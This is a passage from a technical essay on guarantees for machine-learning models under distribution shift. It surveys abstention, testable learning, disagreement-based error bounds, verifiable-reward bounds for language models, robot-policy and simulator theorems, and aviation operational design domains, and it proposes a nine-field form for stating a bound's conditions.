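The learner needs the test inputs in advance because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it until it fills the test set. A rule for declining inputs cannot prevent this if it ignores the test inputs. Rejectron can prevent it, because many test inputs in one place make the disagreement there large. Goldwasser and colleagues ran two tests on handwritten letters. In one, they repeated the inputs that a classifier got wrong. In the other, they mixed capitals into the test set of a classifier trained on lower-case letters. A variant of Rejectron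 that needs no training labels kept accuracy high, and most of the inputs it declined were repeated errors or capitals.

Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best rule in the class has an error of up to η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates both stay below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. Abstaining can also be unfair. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs of faces, where the training data may contain few dark-skinned people. The learner would then abstain mainly on those people, and collecting more varied data would be better.

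Abstention can also require a lot of computation. Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the best rule in the class even when many labels are wrong, and for many classes nobody knows an efficient one. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces it with a procedure that only has to tolerate errors in one of the two labels. The paper's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first splits the inputs by h's output. Among the inputs that h labels 0, it searches for rules that pick out test inputs but almost no training inputs, and abstains on whatever they pick out. It then does the same for the inputs that h labels 1.

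Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, so a class has an efficient learner with abstention exactly when it has an efficient learner for one-sided errors. This probably limits which classes can be learned efficiently with abstention. Conjunctions, such as "the email contains a link and has no subject", are easy to learn from unchanged data, but learning them with abstention under arbitrary shift would solve a problem that has been open since 1984.

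Parity functions, by contrast, allow exact answers far from the training data. Such a function outputs 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and the learner is not told which bits count. If 1 + 1 is counted as 0, the label of a bitwise sum of inputs is the sum of their labels. Training data that include 110 and 011 therefore determine the label of 101, which is their sum. The learner answers every input that is a sum of training inputs and declines the rest.

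### Certifying a model for a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, seek a single verdict on the whole test distribution. Their learner receives the same kinds of data and either rejects the test distribution or accepts it and returns a model. It must meet two requirements, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, the model's test error is at most ε.
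- *Completeness*: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out the trivial learner that always rejects. When the distributions differ, the learner may reject even if the model would have done well.

Such a learner can compare moments, which are averages of products of features. It rejects if any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably between the test inputs and the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, and the moments determine its average. So if the moments match, polynomials that are close on average in training are also close on average on the test inputs. The target is not a polynomial, so the proof also requires one polynomial that is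 never above it and another that is never below it, with a small average squared gap between them in training.

Another method works for rules that divide the space with a plane through the origin. In two dimensions, suppose the training data determine the dividing line to within 1 degree either way. The label is uncertain only in two wedges, which together cover 4 of the 360 degrees around the origin. The learner accepts if few test inputs fall in these wedges, however far the other inputs are from the training data.

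Klivans and colleagues assume nothing about the distribution of test inputs, but they make three other assumptions. The target must belong to a suitable class, such as linear thresholds or decision trees. The training inputs must follow a known distribution, usually a standard Gaussian or the uniform distribution over strings of yes-or-no features. A learner could test this condition too, but photographs or medical records would probably fail. The joint error λ must also be small, because the guarantee for imperfect labels is a constant times λ, plus ε, and no learner can avoid a term proportional to λ. In the blood pressure example, the learner would accept because the readings have not changed, but λ would be 0.15 for rules with a single cutoff.

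The main gain is speed. A learner could already accept or reject by estimating the discrepancy, but all known algorithms for this take exponential time, even for linear thresholds. Testing can still add to the running time. For convex sets in d dimensions, any learner that accepts or rejects takes time exponential in d, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √d.

### A bound from disagreement between models

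It is hard to name a small class of rules that contains the true labelling of photographs. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore use a weaker condition. They start from an identity:

test error of h = training error of h + (test disagreement between h and the truth − training disagreement between h and the truth).

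Nobody can compute the term in brackets without test labels. So they train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs as much as possible, and put the critic in place of the truth. The condition is that the difference in brackets is at least as large for the critic as for the truth. With n_S labelled training examples and n_T unlabelled test inputs held back for this purpose, the test error is then at most

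training error + (test disagreement with the critic − training disagreement with the critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, suppose h has a training error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of training inputs and 30% of test inputs. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the bound is 5% + 28% + 3.4% = 36.4%. With only 68 test inputs, as in some of their experiments, the last term would be about 19%.

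Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the condition is equivalent to the bound itself, because the starting point is an identity. They argue that the condition is plausible because the critic, unlike the true labelling, is chosen to make h look bad. The critics are linear classifiers on the trained network's features, and earlier experiments suggest that such classifiers can do well even after large shifts.

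They tested the bound on 11 image datasets, with shifts that included corrupted images, satellite photographs and medical scans. The table separates *domain-adversarial* training, which makes the features of training and test inputs hard to distinguish, from other training methods. The last column gives the average absolute difference between estimated and actual error for those other methods, in percentage points.

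| Method | Bound held, other training | Bound held, domain-adversarial training | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic uses all features | 100% | 100% | 28 |
| Critic uses only the network's final scores | 98.9% | 75% | 15 |
| Final scores, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 41.7% | 8 |
| Earlier method with the highest coverage | 30% | 18.3% | 7 |

The earlier methods estimate the error rather than bound it from above, so their estimates should be too low about half the time. They were too low much more often, and the gap grew as the true error increased. The critic's bound is too low much less often, but its most reliable version is very loose.

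The failures under domain-adversarial training were predictable. If training and test inputs have the same distribution of features, any critic that uses those features disagrees with h equally often on both. In Zhao and colleagues' example, where matched features had reversed labels, every critic's difference would be 0, so the bound would be close to 0 even though the classifier is wrong on every test input.

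For other kinds of training, the results across datasets are good evidence that the condition often holds for image benchmarks. They don't give the probability that it will hold for a new hospital or camera, because the 11 datasets aren't a random sample of the shifts users will meet. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that relying on past experiments is itself an assumption about future shifts.

### Accuracy on the line

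*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of a wide range of models on ordinary test data with their accuracy on shifted data. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across models for variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task about object poses. The pattern held across network designs, training set sizes and training times, and was more precise than theories of distribution shift would predict.

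Where the pattern holds, improving a model on ordinary data tends to improve it on shifted data too. But the correlation can be strong even if every model loses 30 points of accuracy under the shift. Finding the line for a new shift requires testing at least a few models on labelled data from that shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a related pattern in how often pairs of models agree, which can be measured without labels, but it assumes that the lines for agreement and accuracy are similar.

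The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the pattern and its exceptions. In a model with Gaussian data, whether the pattern holds depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the inputs.

The correlation can even be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can reverse it. They prove a lower bound on the test error of linear classifiers under these conditions. The census models of Aaronson and colleagues show a mild reversal between 102 and 449 columns, though its cause may be different.

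A newer question is whether good results on one shifted dataset predict good results on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines this for language models by testing each model at several points during fine-tuning. A simple correlation would be misleading, because a model that improves on ordinary data tends to improve on every shifted dataset too. The paper therefore removes the part of each score that ordinary performance predicts and correlates what remains. For example, if two shifted scores have a correlation of 0.85 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.9 with ordinary performance, the remaining correlation is only 0.21. Once ordinary performance is known, success on one of these datasets then helps little in predicting success on the other.

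### Scoring answers on the new distribution

Labelled test data makes most of the assumptions unnecessary. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shows this for language models that learn from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. It gives one bound for new prompts from the training distribution and another for prompts from any other distribution.

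The bound for the training distribution has to allow for overfitting, because training chose the model to do well on those prompts. It does this by limiting how much information the model can have absorbed. The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and compressed everything it learned in the new training into C bits. With m training prompts and n answers to each, the expected accuracy on new prompts is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the measured accuracy minus

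(1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

For mathematics, C was 7,726 bits (less than a kilobyte), and the training set had 456,285 questions. With 64 answers per question and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 9 percentage points. Estimating the measured accuracy from a random sample of 4,096 of these questions adds about 2 more points.

For a different distribution, the terms with C disappear. If m′ is the number of scored prompts from the new distribution and n′ the number of answers to each, the margin is

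(1 + 1/√n′) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m′)).

With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is only 2.4 points. It is smaller than the margin for the training distribution because the new prompts had no influence on the model. The margin doesn't depend on how far the new distribution is from the old one, and the bound doesn't require a limit on slopes or a common geometry.

It does need a verifier that can score answers to the new prompts. Such a verifier is realistic for programs with tests or database queries with known results, but not for legal advice or open-ended essays. The model must also be fixed before anyone looks at its scores on these prompts. If a user tries 100 models and keeps the best, a valid margin for that model is 3.6 points instead of 2.4.

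The experiments trained a model in each of four domains (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries) and tested it in the other three. In all 12 cases the lower bound on accuracy was above 0, and in nine it was higher than the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, most of all in general knowledge, where the bound was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. Training on database queries did not help with mathematics, where the bound was 4 points below the original model's accuracy. Finding these differences required scored answers, because they cannot be derived from the distance between the prompts alone.

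### Evidence that comes too late

Test data, labelled or not, describe inputs that already exist. A guarantee based on them covers later inputs only if those inputs come from the same distribution, and no sample can establish that in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before the COVID-19 pandemic. When the first COVID patients arrived, there was no collection of their scans to compare with the training data, so no one could test the inputs or check the labels.

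Once enough of these scans had accumulated, a learner that can abstain could have flagged them as an unusual group. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such checks repeatedly, such as every day on the images a content filter has already processed. This can limit the damage from a shift, but it can't protect the first people affected. For them, a bound can rest only on knowledge of the process behind the data, such as an equation that limits how fast the target can change.

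## How to state the conditions of a bound

Someone might report the bound of 0.81 from the running example as "the model generalizes out of distribution". This wording omits the input, 1.2, the size of the error, and the slope limits used to derive the bound. A reader could conclude that the model is safe to use at 5, where the same formula allows an error of 16.01.

### The fields of a full statement

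A full statement has nine fields, and each one prevents a particular mistake.

| Field | What to write | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Error at one input, average error or largest error | Treating an average as a limit for every input |
| Region or shift | The inputs or test distributions for which the bound holds | Using the bound where its proof doesn't apply |
| Distance | The formula, the features it uses and their units | Getting a smaller bound by rescaling the data |
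| Smoothness constant | Its value, the function it describes and the source of the value | Using the model's steepness in place of the target's |
| Training error | Its value, whether it is an average or a maximum, and the data behind it | Starting from an average where the proof needs a maximum |
| Probability | What varies at random, such as the training sample or the test inputs | Reading confidence in an estimate as a success rate in use |
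| Status of each condition | Proved, measured or assumed | Taking an assumption for a finding |
| Withdrawal | An observation that would show a condition to be false | Keeping the bound after losing its basis |
| Exclusions | Similar uses that the bound doesn't cover | Assuming that it covers them |

The smoothness entry must specify which function the Lipschitz constant belongs to, because the target, the model and the error can each have one. Given only "L = 2", a reader can't tell whether the bound at 1.2 is 0.41, which holds if the constant is for the error, or 0.81, which holds if the target and the model each have that constant. The source of the value matters as much, because the steepest observed slope is only a lower limit on the constant.

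Mistaking the average training error for the maximum also changes the bound. If we know only that the error averages 0.01 on the training interval and has a slope of at most 4, it could be 0 up to about 0.93 and then rise to 0.283 at 1. The bound at 1.2 is then 1.08, because it starts from 0.283 instead of 0.01.

The probability field would keep readers from misreading the 93% in Knuth and colleagues' robot-planning guarantee as the share of flights that stay within the limit.

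One condition can need two status entries. In the running example, an engineer might measure the target's slope between 0 and 1 but have to assume a limit on it between 1 and 1.2. Listing the condition only as "measured" would hide the assumed limit, which is the part that matters for the query.

A useful withdrawal entry names something people could observe before the model does harm. An error of 0.9 at 1.2 would refute the bound, but only after someone has relied on it. A measurement at 1.1 could come earlier. Suppose the model returns 0.5 at 1, so the target there is at most 0.51. If the target is 0.75 at 1.1, its average slope between the two points is at least 2.4, and the bound no longer has a basis, even if the prediction at 1.2 later proves accurate.

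### The running example in full

With every field filled in, the claim about the running example could read as follows:

> For every input x from 1 to 1.2, the prediction h(x) differs from the true value f(x) by at most 0.01 + 4(x − 1), which is 0.81 at x = 1.2. The distance x − 1 is in the units of the training data. A noiseless measurement of f at x = 1 showed an error of at most 0.01. It follows from the formula for h that its slope is at most 2 between 1 and 1.2. An engineer who knows the process estimates that the slope of f is also at most 2 there, but nobody has measured it beyond 1. The bound involves no probability, and it assumes that the relation from input to output is the same as in training. It no longer applies if any measurement implies that the slope of f exceeds 2 between 1 and 1.2 or that the relation has changed. It doesn't cover inputs below 0 or above 1.2, or a retrained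 model.

The weakest part of this statement is the engineer's estimate. If the target's slope limit is 3 instead of 2, the bound becomes

|e(1.2)| ≤ 0.01 + (3 + 2) × 0.2 = 1.01,

which rules out nothing when outputs lie between 0 and 1. A report should therefore show how the figure changes with the constant.

| Limit on the target's slope | Bound if the model's slope is at most 2 | Bound if the model's output is the same at 1 and 1.2 |
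|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.01 |

It should also give the value at which the bound becomes vacuous. This is 2.95 if we know only the model's slope limit, and 4.95 if we have run the model and found the same output at both points. An engineer who can't choose between 2 and 2.5 may still be quite sure that the slope is below 4.95, and therefore that the second bound is not vacuous, even though its exact size remains uncertain.

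The other numbers in the formula should be treated the same way, though they matter less here. Doubling the training error to 0.02 raises the bound only to 0.82. The effect of the slope limit also depends on distance. At 1.01, raising the target's limit from 2 to 3 changes the bound from 0.05 to 0.06.

Bounds with stronger assumptions are also sensitive to their constants. The curvature bound rises from 0.107 to 0.139 if the curvature limit is 3 instead of 2. The bound for analytic functions rises from 0.12 to 0.41 if the error function's largest absolute value in the complex ellipse is 10 instead of 1.

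### A lemma about robot policies

The form can also help a reader examine a published result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, train robots to imitate expert demonstrations. They build on *diffusion policies*, which turn random numbers step by step into an action that suits the robot's current situation. At each step, a network supplies an arrow that points toward more likely actions, and these arrows form a vector field.

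EnergyFlow has the network return a single number, the energy, and derives the field's arrows from the energy's slope. A field that is the slope of a single function is *conservative*. It can't rank action A above B, B above C and C above A, just as a hiker can't walk in a circle and go downhill all the way.

Their out-of-distribution lemma applies to the conservative field that the robot learns. With probability at least 1 − δ,

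squared test error ≤ squared training error + discrepancy + constant × MΛL/√n.

Both errors are averages measured against the true field. The number of training examples is n. M limits the length of the arrows, Λ limits the weights on the network's features, and L limits how fast those features change with the input. For an unconstrained field, the last term contains B√d instead of L, where B limits the size of the features and d is the number of action dimensions. Ji and colleagues conclude that conservative fields have a better guarantee when d is large.

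| Field | Entry for the lemma |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Average squared error of the field, not the robot's success rate |
| Region or shift | Any test distribution, with an added discrepancy |
| Distance | The discrepancy, without a definition for vector fields or an estimate |
| Smoothness constant | L, which describes the model's features |
| Training error | Error against the true field, which the training loss gives only up to an unknown constant |
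| Probability | The draw of training examples |
| Status | Assumes that the true field belongs to the class and is the same in training and use |
| Withdrawal | None |
| Exclusions | None |

The status entry needs the closest reading. The proof starts from Ben-David and colleagues' three-term bound and drops the joint error λ as "negligible" because it assumes that the true field belongs to the class. Under that assumption λ is exactly 0, so this step is sound. But the class contains only fields derived from weighted sums of the network's features, with limited weights, so a true field can be conservative without belonging to it. In that case λ may be large, and measuring it requires test data.

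The discrepancy needs a new definition because the original one counts disagreements between yes-or-no rules. For squared errors, it can be defined by comparing the average squared gap between two fields on training inputs with the same average on test inputs, and taking the largest difference over all pairs in the class. The learned field and the true one are both in the class, so the test error exceeds the training error by at most the discrepancy. Without a value for the discrepancy, however, the lemma does not limit the error in any actual new situation.

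The conservative constraint enters this bound through L and B√d, which appear only in the term for the finite training sample. This term shrinks as n grows, so the lemma supports a claim about how many demonstrations a robot needs. It doesn't show that the constraint reduces the effect of a shift, because the proof doesn't compare the discrepancies of the two classes.

Even the saving in demonstrations is uncertain, because L can grow with the dimension too. If the features are the inputs themselves and the inputs have length at most 1, then B = 1 and L = √d, so the two bounds are equal. The conservative class also isn't a restriction of the unconstrained class. In one dimension, with the single feature x², the unconstrained class contains the multiples of x², while the conservative class contains the multiples of its slope, 2x. Every continuous field in one dimension is conservative, so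 restricting the unconstrained class to conservative fields would have left it unchanged.

Ji and colleagues also show that if the field's error is at most η everywhere, the error in the robot's preference between two actions is at most η times the distance between those actions. The out-of-distribution lemma can't supply this η, because it bounds only an average. They call the condition mild because networks with bounded weights are Lipschitz, but limiting how fast a network's output changes doesn't make its error small.

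The EnergyFlow experiments moved objects in simulated tasks increasingly far from their usual starting positions, and at the highest level also moved the targets. EnergyFlow had higher success rates than two unconstrained methods under medium and large changes. This is useful evidence that the method is robust on these tasks, but weak evidence for the lemma, because the tests didn't measure the field's error or the discrepancy and didn't vary d on its own. EnergyFlow's output layers also differed from those of the standard diffusion policy and used a technique that limits their steepness, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

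### Fitting a simulator to recordings

Robots often learn in simulation because practice on real hardware is slow and risky. *Domain randomization* varies the simulator's physical parameters, such as mass and friction, between training episodes, in the hope that the learned behavior will also work on the real robot. *Offline domain randomization* uses recordings of the real robot to choose the range of variation. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) studies a version that fits a Gaussian distribution over the parameters, choosing the mean and spread that make the recorded movements most probable.

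Their strongest theorem concerns N recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. As N grows, the fitted distribution converges with probability 1 to a single point, the true parameters. The guarantee therefore covers physical parameters, not the robot's performance. It also gives no error for any particular N, such as 10,000.

The proof does contain an inequality for finite N. It concerns the average log-likelihood, which measures how well a candidate distribution explains the data. The probability that this average is off by 3ε or more for some candidate is at most

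2 · (4DL/ε)^d · exp(−Nε²/(2M²)),

where D is the diameter of the set of candidates, d is the number of fitted quantities, L is a Lipschitz constant and M limits the size of the log-likelihood. To turn this into a limit on the error in the parameters, one must know how much worse the wrong parameters explain the data. Fickinger and colleagues prove that this difference is positive but not how large it is.

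L limits how fast the log-likelihood of a transition changes with the fitted mean and spread, not how sharply the robot's motion changes with its position. This makes the theorem's condition more plausible. When a robot's hand hits a table, a tiny change in position can change the motion abruptly, but Fickinger and colleagues argue that a small change in mass or friction usually changes the probabilities only slightly.

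They give a sufficient condition for this assumption. Suppose the probability density of the next state has first and second derivatives with respect to the physical parameters of at most G₁ and G₂, and every recorded transition has density at least c under every candidate. Then one can take

L = (G₁ + G₂/2)/c.

For example, suppose the simulator predicts a single number and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. Suppose also that the prediction moves one for one with a single parameter, whose allowed values can put the prediction up to 0.5 away from a recorded state. Then G₁ is about 24, G₂ is about 399 and c is about 0.000015, so the formula gives an L of 15 million. Calculating L directly gives about 1,200.

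The difference in L has little effect on how much data the inequality requires, because L appears inside a logarithm. With D = 1, ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, N is about 120 million for the larger L and 74 million for the smaller one. In the running example, by contrast, the bound rises in proportion to the slope limits. The lower limit c matters more than L, because M is at least |ln c| and N grows with M².

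The assumption that c is positive is also the most restrictive of the numbered assumptions. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes common distributions such as the Gaussian, whose density has no positive lower limit over all possible states. They relax it for a weaker theorem, in which large deviations become increasingly unlikely but are not ruled out, and keep it for the strong one. My example above meets it only because the distance is capped at 0.5.

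The strong theorem also assumes that the recorded transitions are independent draws. Successive transitions in a recording are not independent, because each begins in the state where the previous one ended, although Fickinger and colleagues say the assumption holds whenever a fixed, stationary rule controlled the robot during recording. Their weaker theorem does not need independence if the statistical pattern of the recording is stable over time.

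The recordings must also contain information about every parameter. If a block never slides in any recording, many values of its friction may fit the data equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that the method then approaches the set of parameters that fit the data equally well, but does not identify the true ones.

The guarantee extends beyond the recorded states because the problem description assumes that some setting of the simulator's parameters matches the real robot exactly. The numbered list of conditions omits this assumption. If it holds, the right parameters determine the robot's behavior even in states that were never recorded. It fails if the simulator leaves something out, such as the stretch in a cable, because then no setting matches the robot.

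An appendix gives a bound for this case. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real and fitted probabilities of the next state. For a task with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the robot's shortfall from the best possible total reward is at most its shortfall in the fitted simulator plus 4H²Δ. The total reward can't exceed H, so for 100 steps the bound is vacuous once Δ reaches 0.0025. The proof supports 2H²Δ in place of 4H²Δ, which raises this threshold to 0.005. Δ is a maximum over all states, including ones that nobody has recorded, so its value has to be an assumption.

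Fickinger and colleagues devote a section to how their assumptions can fail, so most of the form is easy to fill in. A withdrawal entry could be a set of held-out recordings that no parameter setting explains well, since that would show that none of the simulators matches the real robot.

### Operational design domains in aviation

In regulated engineering, an *operational design domain* is a description of the conditions a system is designed to work in. The idea comes from the car industry, where the description might list road types, speeds and weather. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted it for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management.

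In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests questions for authorities to put to applicants, and several of them match fields of the form:

| Field | Question for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Region or shift | What are the boundaries of the intended domain? |
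| Training error and its evidence | How did the applicant select the data, and are they representative? |
| Status of each condition | Does the validation evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? |
| Withdrawal | How will the operator detect drifting data and falling performance? |
| Exclusions | What should nobody use the system for? |

The list has no question about how steep the target is or what a stated probability refers to. An authority could still raise both when it asks how an applicant verified that the model generalizes.

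The guidance is still developing. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and a proposed third issue in June 2026. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to individual areas of aviation.

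EASA and the company Daedalean ran two joint projects on neural networks. The first, which ended with a report in March 2020, examined whether developers can guarantee the performance of such networks. The second led to their *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024). A later research project, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to meet EASA's requirements, and one of its tasks was a "generalization guarantee". In slides on the project, EASA notes a lack of tools for checking whether data are complete and representative.

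Stefani (2026) explains that EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate the "completeness" of the operational design domain. Suppose a domain has ten conditions, such as visibility and time of day, each divided into five bands. Five well-chosen examples can cover every band of every condition. But there are almost 10 million combinations, and a million examples can cover at most about a tenth of them. Whether the data count as complete therefore depends on whether the applicant has to cover every band or every combination of bands.

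Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system's operation into requirements for its machine-learning component. Defining a domain for the system and another for the component remains a key difficulty.

Declaring a domain doesn't bound the error inside it. To bound the error on inputs that fall between the tested ones, a developer still needs a smoothness limit. Random tests drawn from real operation can replace that limit, but they support a claim only about the average error. The domain is only one of the nine fields in the statement.

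### When a full statement seems too narrow

An engineer could object that a bound with so many conditions is unusable. In the running example, the full statement covers a stretch of length 0.2 beyond the data, allows an error of 0.81 and depends on an unchecked estimate. A user who wants to know whether the model works may learn little from it, and a competitor with a vaguer claim may look better.

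Leaving a condition out of the statement of a bound makes the claim vaguer but doesn't extend it to more inputs, because the proof still depends on that condition. If a user reads the full conditions and finds the bound too narrow, they have learned that it doesn't guarantee the model's behavior on all the inputs they need.

A full statement can also be more useful than a single figure because it contains the formula. If an application tolerates an error of 0.1, then 0.01 + 4r ≤ 0.1, so inputs can be at most 0.0225 from the training data. If the target's slope limit is 3, the maximum distance is 0.018. Developers can collect data until every expected input is that close, or have the system reject inputs further away. Knuth and colleagues' planner used a narrow bound this way by keeping the robot inside the region where the bound held.

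Stating the region where a bound holds is useful only if someone can tell whether an input is inside it. The distance from an input to the nearest training example is easy to compute, but a discrepancy between distributions is a property of a whole collection of inputs, so a user with a single input can't check it. When a bound depends on such a discrepancy, testing the model on labelled data from the new setting is often a better use of effort.

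Full statements also take time to write and check. Under EASA's principle for software tools, which is a reasonable rule here, a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the evidence should be in proportion to the risk. By the same rule, a model that suggests values for an engineer to recalculate needs less documentation than one that guides a landing.

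A long statement with nine completed fields can look rigorous even when the decisive constant is a guess. Putting the weakest condition first reduces this risk and gives a short version to readers who won't study the full statement: "If the target's slope stays at or below 2 up to 1.2, which nobody has measured, the error there is at most 0.81."
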